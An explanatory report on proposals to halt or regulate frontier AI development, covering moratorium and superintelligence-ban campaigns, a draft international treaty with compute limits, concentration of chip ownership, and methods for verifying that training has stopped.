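# Can AI Development Be Halted at Large Firms, or Should Independent Regulators Oversee It?

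## What would a moratorium stop, and why do some people prefer a regulator?

A moratorium on artificial intelligence (AI) is a binding halt, temporary or open-ended, to a defined kind of AI development. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Few companies can pay for the computing these models need, and some rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft or Amazon. Supporters of a moratorium want governments to stop these large firms from building more powerful systems until someone can show that the systems are safe. Many opponents share the worry about safety but doubt that any government could enforce a halt. They would prefer an independent regulator, a public body that has legal powers over the companies and makes decisions that neither they nor the government of the day can dictate.

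### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights or parameters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) describes an automated process that sets hundreds of billions to trillions of these numbers. In the first stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of errors. Further training makes the model more useful and teaches it to refuse some requests.

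Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. Engineers usually measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter per fragment of training text, so a network with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, because algorithms and data improve over time and the same number of calculations then produces a more capable model.

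When training ends, the company has a file of weights. It can keep the model for its own use, sell access through its own servers, or publish the weights ("open weights"). Once it publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model, and nobody can recall it.

A rule could apply at any of these steps. Governments could restrict who buys chips, or make owners register them. Data is harder to restrict, since people can copy it without leaving much trace, and the main proposals for a halt limit chips and training instead. One such limit is a compute threshold, a set number of FLOP above which a company must stop or ask permission. Governments could also leave training alone and require approval before release, or regulate only what people do with finished models. In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, then the White House science adviser, responded to talk of pulling the plug on AI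 by doubting that there was "a single plug", according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). Her doubt is reasonable, since a company under a release ban, for example, can still train a stronger model and use it internally.

### Halting, pacing and the other "moratorium"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using the same words for different policies. A moratorium could halt training, which would prevent a more capable model from being created, or halt release, which would keep an existing model from customers. An example of a halt to release came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models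 for every customer. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that the models had launched three days earlier. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and an order about access to two finished models does not prevent work on the next one.

Pacing is weaker than either. It means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in September 2026 and wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is to give companies enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have.

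The fourth policy is a ten-year "moratorium" on enforcing state and local AI laws, which Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed in May 2025. It would have left companies free to keep developing AI. *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Lichfield, 2025) pointed out that most of the affected state laws limit how people use AI, as a speed limit does for cars, and that few restrict what developers may build. After the first attempt failed, Republican lawmakers revived the idea in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 cut the period to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

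One bill can also contain both policies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September 2026 that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. Someone who reads that a senator supports or opposes "the AI moratorium" therefore needs to check which policy the term refers to.

### The 2023 letter and its critics

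The current dispute began in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, and Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first to sign. The signers wanted a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors". If companies could not arrange one quickly, they argued, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

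Later accounts often leave out two parts of the letter. The signers said that they did not want to pause AI development in general, and they wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which independent experts would then audit. They also asked for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI and for the tracking of large pools of computing power. The letter's supporters therefore wanted a short moratorium followed by lasting oversight, and did not present the two as alternatives.

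Critics objected to the letter for different reasons, which Meyer (2023) sorted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. The linguist Emily Bender thought the signers were exaggerating what AI could do and so helping companies sell it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that a pause would do nothing about existing harms, such as misinformation and leaks of personal data. Neither objection concerns whether a halt is possible.

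Others argued that a moratorium was not feasible. Tim Hwang, head of the data company FiscalNote, thought it impractical "to tell an entire industry to stop making money". The investor Daniel Petre questioned whether Chinese or Russian developers would stop if American companies did. ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?* added that many systems were proprietary and that a company with large investments to protect was unlikely to heed an order. In the same article, Greg Benson, chief scientist at the software company SnapLogic, called a pause "virtually impossible" because individuals could increasingly build and run their own language models.

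The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the most quoted objection to a moratorium, but it was narrower than its reputation. He wrote that there was "no realistic way to implement a moratorium" and stop every team "unless governments step in". He objected to government action because he thought it would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent. These are reasons not to want a state-enforced halt, but they leave open whether a state could enforce one.

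Some critics proposed a regulator instead. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, accepted the need for regulation but not for a moratorium. Wordliczek, in *It's time to set up a global regulatory regime for AI*, proposed a global body with sanctions for violators. It would be modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose 193 member countries work to common safety standards. Wordliczek doubted that a shutdown would stop malign laboratories from training advanced models. The same doubt applies to a global regulator, which would have to find those laboratories before it could sanction them. Open Future, a European think tank, raised the issue of wider access to AI in its reply to the letter.

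No general pause followed. Governments responded to the letter's subject with institutions and left the pace of training to the companies. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute, though the institute evaluates companies' models only on a voluntary basis. At the United Nations, an advisory body called for global governance of AI the same year, and two agreements in 2024 provided a mandate for it, according to a timeline in UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) said that none of the calls to put the brakes on AI had made "the slightest difference", which is too strong if it covers politics as well as training.

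The letter also led its supporters to spell out what a working halt would involve. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Pause For Thought* summarises a debate whose participants reached some agreement on this. Governments would ban models above a compute cut-off such as that of GPT-4, monitor high-performance chips to enforce the ban at home, and stop exporting those chips to countries that refused to join. An agency like the US Food and Drug Administration might regulate smaller models. The participants still disagreed about whether such a pause could work and whether it would do good. Some opponents feared that it would confine safety research to weaker models and drive other research underground or into countries with looser rules.

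### From a pause to a prohibition

By late 2025 the best-known demand had changed to a ban on superintelligence. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on its development until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. The signatories include five Nobel laureates and figures from the political left and right, and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

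The signers describe the demand in different ways. One, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Nobody can tell in advance whether a training run will produce such a system, so the statement alone gives an inspector nothing to measure.

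Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California presented a draft treaty at a 2026 conference. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in monitored facilities. At half their top speed, 16 such chips would need roughly two to four years to reach the upper limit, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The treaty would also restrict research into better training algorithms, because these could otherwise make the compute limits obsolete.

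Companies have already exceeded the proposed upper limit on training. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the amount they would allow. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. To prohibit a future technology, they would forbid new training runs above this limit but let people keep using existing models.

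Scher and colleagues' case for going so far starts from the risk of extinction, which they say many experts put at around 10%. But in a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most gave a lower one. Scher and colleagues also argue that a partial halt would fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

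They accept that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, and that theirs would forgo useful AI and give up the American lead. They reject a regulator because they think regulators, like everyone else, lack the necessary knowledge: "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values". An agency cannot certify a model as safe if no test for safety exists. A reader who thinks the danger is much smaller, or expects engineers to solve the problem as they build, has far less reason to accept the losses from a halt.

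Governments have not adopted a moratorium. Hersey (2026) reports in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* that a British minister rejected a call in the House of Lords for an international moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, has since argued in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should ban its development at home first and then build a coalition for a global ban. The Montreal researcher David Krueger went further in September 2026, calling for an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development" in an interview with Vennavally-Rao (2026), *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*. Hahn repeats an old objection in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, calling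 a pause "structurally unlikely".

### The argument under test

Different critics have supplied different parts of the case against a moratorium and for a regulator. Put together, it has five premises.

1. **A few private firms hold the computing power and data.** Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, spoke in September 2026 of a handful of men with almost unlimited power over AI, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Figures on who owns the chips, the cloud capacity and the data would support or weaken the premise. So would the record of newcomers: if small teams can match frontier models cheaply, the firms hold less than they seem to.

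2. **States therefore cannot see or stop what these firms do.** The "therefore" needs its own evidence, because having few firms to watch could also make a government's job easier. Large training runs that went undetected would count in favour, as would gaps in the law that leave officials without power to act. Reliable ways of detecting such runs would count against, and so would cases in which a government ordered a powerful company to stop and it did.

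3. **A ban would bind only the compliant.** This is Petre's point about China and Russia, and it applies equally to companies that hide their work. Bans on other technologies offer a test. The premise gains support if the banned work moved abroad or went underground, and loses it if the bans held among parties with strong reasons to cheat. It also matters whether control over chips can restrain a country that never agreed to stop.

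4. **An independent, transparent regulator could do more.** The relevant evidence is what regulators of aircraft, medicines, nuclear plants and banks have made large companies do against their wishes, and how often those companies have captured the regulator. This premise is hard to combine with the second. A regulator has to see inside the same firms, so proof that states cannot do so would damage the case for both policies.

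5. **Wider access to AI would reduce the firms' power.** Access can mean open weights, publicly funded computing or a right to use the firms' services on fair terms, and each could have a different effect. Customers leaving the large firms would be evidence for the premise, as would outside researchers finding faults that a company had missed or hidden. It would count against the premise if the same firms earned the money from hosting the open models. A separate cost would fall on oversight, because each published model adds to the number of people whom a regulator has to reach.

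## Does the concentration of computing power and data make large firms harder to stop?

The first premise of the case against a moratorium is that a few private firms hold the computing power and data. This is mostly true of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and money behind AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The claim is harder to test for data because companies seldom publish how much they hold.

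### Who owns and who uses the computing power

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, or roughly five million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the amount of computing power that matches the top speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use. The table combines estimates of use from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the main owners listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

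| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
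| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

Together these five probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and fields such as biology and robotics. A halt to frontier training would leave most of that work legal, so an inspector could not assume that the owner of a busy data centre was breaking the rules.

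According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, companies own 80% of all AI supercomputers, which leaves at most a fifth for governments, universities and everyone else, and the government share has declined. But most of the hardware is on one government's territory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

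### What a frontier model costs

Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's data, that the most expensive known training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The estimate covers the energy and a share of the hardware's price for a single run.

Developing a model costs far more than its final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating training data. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company's total bill for computing and infrastructure, which includes serving customers, was nearly $10 billion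 in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

These figures help explain why no university trains a frontier model. They also show a gap in the usual design of a moratorium. A compute threshold applies to one training run at a time, but about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing went to other things. A company that obeyed the threshold could continue with smaller experiments and prepare for a better large run after the halt. Epoch AI also notes that a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

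### Who holds the data

Large firms have a clear advantage in user data. OpenAI serves around one billion people, whose requests and corrections show where its models fail. A newcomer has no such record. Google and Meta also know what people search for, watch and click, and they already use large models to choose content and advertisements.

Large firms have an advantage in licensing archives, such as a newspaper's back issues, mainly because they have more money. A publisher can license the same archive to several developers unless a contract forbids it, so one company's purchase doesn't necessarily shut out the others. Prices and terms are often confidential, so any ranking of who holds the most licensed text is unreliable.

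A company with spare chips can make some of the training data it lacks by having a model generate it. This is called synthetic data, and OpenAI's 2024 research budget included computing time to produce it. Part of the concentration in data therefore follows from the concentration in chips. Customers can also make synthetic data, on a smaller scale, by paying for a strong model's answers. User data is probably the hardest kind for a rival to obtain.

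### One training run, worked through

Suppose that a company uses 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ calculations per second, which is about the speed of an H100. The chips lose time waiting for data and for one another, so they achieve 40% of their top speed. The run lasts 90 days, and each day has 86,400 seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the example is close to the scale of a recent frontier model. The cluster would take about seven hours to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

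A cluster of 100,000 AI chips would use roughly a fifth to a quarter as much electricity as a large city. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so the chips alone would need about 100 megawatts (MW). Servers, networking and cooling roughly double the total, to 200 MW. Data from a real site give a slightly lower estimate. xAI's Colossus, with about 200,000 chips in March 2025, required about 300 MW, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 150 MW. San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 MW on average.

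Outsiders can find sites of this size. Epoch AI researchers compiled *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and estimated some sites' power from the cooling equipment visible outside. They expect these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia close in size to the example, with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW for its computing hardware.

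But electricity use is becoming a weaker clue to a training run of any given size. On 1 December 2026 a Google site in Fort Wayne began operating with 383,000 H100-equivalents and only 173 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. At that efficiency, the hardware in the example would need about 45 MW, and Epoch AI finds data centres below 100 MW harder to spot. A company could also reduce its power draw by using half the chips for twice as long. Satellite images also don't show whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, which is a matter for the inspection methods in the next section.

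### Why concentration could hinder a halt

The argument that concentration protects the firms rests on their money, secrecy, expertise and political influence. Money allows them to build in several countries. A site in the United Arab Emirates, used by OpenAI and owned by the Emirati company G42, opened with 253,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the example's cluster. If the US government ordered a halt at home, it would also have to deal with capacity abroad. Large investments also give the firms more reason to resist a halt. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were on course to spend $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and much of that spending makes sense only if demand for AI keeps growing.

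There is good evidence that large firms keep their computing capacity secret, at least from the public. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed how its capacity, measured in electrical power, has grown over time. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. A government that relied on public information would be poorly informed, but an official who could demand Google's records would not face the same uncertainty.

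Expertise is expensive and scarce too. In an earlier study of training costs, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of the cost of developing a model to research staff. Regulators have to recruit from the same group or accept the companies' explanations. The firms' political influence could stop a law from passing, though lobbying would threaten a regulator's independence as much as it would threaten a moratorium.

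### Why it could also help

Concentration also gives officials few places to watch. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has an estimated 1.475 million H100-equivalents, draws up to 1,246 MW for its computing hardware and cost about $47 billion. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Companies cannot build on this scale without power connections and construction permits. Governments could also act through the cloud companies that developers depend on. If OpenAI ignored an order to stop training, officials could order Microsoft and Oracle to cut off its access to their chips.

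However, the number of models a rule covers depends on where it sets the compute threshold. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On current trends, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator could keep the list short by raising the threshold every year. But if training methods improve, safety may require lowering the threshold, which would make the list grow even faster.

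The supply of chips is much more concentrated than their ownership. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures it, mostly in Taiwan, using machines that print fine patterns on silicon with ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced of these machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the fast memory, which TSMC joins to the processor. Nearly all leading AI chips pass through TSMC, and Nvidia's designs provided over 66% of the AI computing power in use at the end of 2025. Four or five customers provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI.

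Governments have already used these bottlenecks. American export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC and forced it to build a separate supply chain. PauseAI, which campaigns for a global ban on superintelligence, writes in *Building the Pause Button* that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, intended mostly for use if Taiwan is invaded. The group writes that in some ways "the Pause button is already built".

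Shutting down chip production would not disable the roughly 20 million AI chips that the main designers had shipped by late 2025. Epoch AI found that developers typically published the last frontier model trained on a leading chip 3.9 years after the chip's release. Cutting off supply could therefore take years to halt training, although it would soon prevent the largest firms from expanding. To stop a training run already under way, officials need control over the data centre.

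Data has no equivalent of ASML or TSMC because it is easy to copy. If a court ordered one company to delete an archive, the publisher and rival developers would still have copies, and there would probably be others on the open web. PauseAI makes a similar point about software, which it calls "just information", but adds that governments do ban some information, such as child sexual abuse material. That comparison works better for a published model than for training data. Police can recognise illegal images by their content, whereas the text that trains a frontier model is mostly ordinary writing that people may lawfully keep. A government could restrict what one firm does with its customers' conversations, which might slow the firm down, but the firm could still train on everything else.

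### How long the control points last

Chip manufacturing is likely to stay concentrated for several years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 without foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes that year, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

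Governments have less control over chips after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. That would be enough for six clusters of the size in the worked example, if someone gathered the chips in one place. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

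*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines what else could weaken these controls, and whether governments could still restrain AI development later if they decided the risks required it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped write the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which the paper uses as its model of restraint. Under that treaty, states would limit training runs, unmonitored chips and research. They would also track new chips from the factory and check one another's compliance.

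Existing models could keep running unless they were "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett defines this term broadly to include systems that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop such a system, or be modified to do either.

The plan focuses on training because trained models are much harder to contain. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and there is no known way to prove to another country that a company has deleted them all. Barnett concludes that a halt can succeed only if it comes before anyone trains a dangerous model.

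The paper lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates how easily they could reverse each one. Barnett considers four reversible, including company influence and a lack of credible penalties. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to unknown owners and a growing dependence on AI in everyday life. The remaining five are almost impossible to reverse. They include the release of a dangerous model and better training methods, which nobody can make researchers forget.

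Barnett thinks the opportunity to halt AI development is shrinking because of four trends. Most chips are still in the United States, but smuggling and legal sales are spreading them, and the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. Researchers are learning to split a training run between distant sites, which could let a developer combine many clusters that are each too small to monitor. Companies are trying to automate AI research, which would make limits on human researchers less useful. They are also building more capable models, and nobody could verify that these had been deleted.

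Several of these trends stem from a fall in the computing power needed for training. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the run in the worked example needed 60 times less computing power every year, then after about two years the 16 H100 chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could complete it in 90 days. At a factor of 3, reaching that point would take about eight years. Both calculations assume that the improvement continues at a steady rate and works equally well on a few chips. The factor of 60 comes from a blog post by Scher about "catch-up" progress, meaning the fall in computing power needed to match what someone else has already achieved. Scher writes in the title only that the rate "might actually be" that high.

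Barnett does not say when the window will close. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early by tracking existing chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, developing monitoring devices for chips, requiring companies to report on their models' abilities, and beginning talks between the United States and China. These steps would not stop development now, and Barnett describes their costs as relatively small.

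A critic could accept all of these trends and still argue that governments are not losing the power to stop large firms, and in some respects are gaining it. The five biggest owners' share of computing power has risen, and OpenAI and Anthropic have recently expanded faster than the industry as a whole. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if the two companies had 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled it each year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training runs at this scale need very large sites. Barnett accepts that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but argues that there could still be enough untracked chips to defeat a halt. That is a reason to doubt that governments could keep everyone else from catching up, but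 it does not show that Google or OpenAI could defy an order to stop.

How much a halt at the large firms would achieve therefore depends on how long others would need to catch up. They are close behind now. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's general index, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills. But these gaps, like the estimates of falling costs, date from a period when large firms spent billions of dollars on experiments and their rivals could learn from the results. A halt that covered those experiments would probably slow the rivals too. How much it slowed them would depend on whether better training methods require large experiments or only good ideas, which researchers have not settled. If ideas are enough, the halt's success would depend on the treaty's limits on research,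 which Barnett expects to be difficult to enforce. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, for example, but researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

Some of Barnett's precautions would also have larger drawbacks than the word "small" suggests. One proposal is to restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steer them towards renting from the cloud instead. This would keep the hardware where inspectors could find it, but universities and start-ups would depend even more on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which is the opposite of what advocates of wider access want.

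## How could anyone check that a company had stopped?

A government that orders a halt needs to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, without relying on the company's word. Scher and colleagues build much of their draft treaty around this kind of verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had earlier surveyed the available methods and rated their feasibility. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) turned many of the same methods into a design called the Compute Pause Button. These researchers mostly want a halt to be possible, so their optimism about a method deserves more doubt than their admissions that one is weak.

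### Defining what has to stop

Inspectors need a rule based on something they can measure. Scher and colleagues count any process that adjusts a model's weights as a training run, including later fine-tuning and large searches for the best training settings. Their treaty sets three limits on computation, the highest of which is 10²⁴ calculations. The previous section's example cluster, at 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second, would reach that limit in about seven hours (10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds).

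| Limit in the draft treaty | FLOP | Time for the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Training needs approval and monitoring | 10²² | 4 minutes |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 42 minutes |
| Ban on training a new model | 10²⁴ | 6.9 hours |

Scher and colleagues give a shorter time, about 2.8 hours for 100,000 H100 chips, because they assume faster and less precise arithmetic. By either estimate, monthly inspections would come far too late. The treaty therefore requires inspection before the run. A company planning to train between the lower and upper limits would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and the company could use only techniques from an agreed list. This would expose almost everything a developer wants to keep secret. To limit the damage, the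 treaty requires a log of what inspectors open and forbids them to take data away.

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a higher ceiling, 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in about three days. Because training methods improve, they suggest lowering the ceiling whenever a model matches an earlier one's test results with less compute. Under the treaty, a technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it.

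### Registering the chips

The register would list every group of chips above the treaty's limit of 16 H100s, and any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory that AI chips use. Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, worked on the same task or were connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. Each country would have 120 days to compile its register, and would then update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

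Scher and colleagues expect small groups of chips to take longer to cover. They would have inspectors at every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then cover sites with more than 1,000 by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100. The rest would have two years. Since most AI chips are in a few large sites, the early stages would cover most of the computing power.

Officials could compare the declarations with the sales records of chip designers and server makers to find chips that buyers had not declared. New chips are easier to trace because, according to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Chips that left the legal market years ago are harder to trace, and the smuggling estimates in the previous section suggest there are hundreds of thousands of them. A register needs no new technology. The authorities would learn from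 it how much computing power each company has, which most developers keep secret, but not how the companies train their models.

Servers around the world could eventually locate chips by sending each one a signal and estimating its position from how quickly it replies. Scher and Thiergart think this would take two to four years to introduce, and they doubt current chips are secure enough to withstand interference by a government.

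### Inspecting the sites

At a declared data centre, inspectors would count the chips, compare a sample of serial numbers with the register, and install cameras to check that nobody added or removed chips. All of this is possible now. These checks would reveal the company's hardware and its layout, but not its code or data. They also would not show what the chips are calculating.

Undeclared sites are a much bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart were more cautious, writing that searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, and they recommended tracking the chips instead. Newer sites such as Google's in Fort Wayne need less electricity for the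 same computing, which supports the more cautious view.

Intelligence agencies might never find the smaller sites, which are still large enough to break the rule. On the assumptions used for the example cluster, 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared site would have to tell training apart from lawful work, such as answering customers' questions, even though both consist of the same basic arithmetic. Switching off the chips would ensure that training there had stopped, but it would stop the lawful work too. Inspectors could also read the code, which is possible today but would expose the company's most valuable secrets. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need less access.

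One method is to slow the connections between chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must constantly exchange corrections to its weights. A model that answers questions needs only a small group of closely connected chips, and little more than text passes in and out. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments needed a check soon, because it uses existing equipment and reveals no code. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues now question how long the method will remain useful, citing research in which Google DeepMind trained models across distant sites with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed and got similar results.

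Inspectors could also repeat part of the work. The company would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors would rerun a few short segments on other computers and compare the results. A match would be good evidence that the chips had done what the company declared. In principle the inspectors need to learn only whether the results match, but this would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, and none exists.

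Inspectors could also measure a site's power use and network traffic while watching it run an approved program. After that, they would need only the measurements, and would ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Scher and Thiergart think the measurements would be too easy to fake if inspectors didn't see the code first.

A data centre would probably need several of these methods at once. Its operator would add up all the work that inspectors had confirmed and show that too little capacity was left over for a forbidden run. The treaty's low limit makes this very demanding. In 30 days the example cluster performs

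4 × 10¹⁹ × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

and a forbidden run needs only about 1% of that. The operator would have to account for 99% of the cluster's calculations. Ordinary engineering can leave a bigger gap, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an illustration by Scher and Thiergart, a company declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is five times the treaty's limit on new models. With a limit of 10²⁵, the same operator would need to account for only about 90% of the month's work. A low threshold protects better against improvements in training methods, but it is harder to verify.

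Slower connections between chips avoid much of this difficulty, because inspectors do not have to account for every calculation if the chips cannot work together on a large training run.

### Building the limit into the hardware

The Pause Button design combines hardware controls, tracking of chips and their buyers, and laws such as export controls and production quotas. The hardware controls differ from inspections because the chips themselves would stop when they reached a limit.

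In the simplest version, each chip has a licence for a fixed number of calculations. Once the chip has used them up, it shuts down or slows sharply until an outside authority renews the licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add this to existing chips within a year through a software update, but the software version would offer little protection against tampering.

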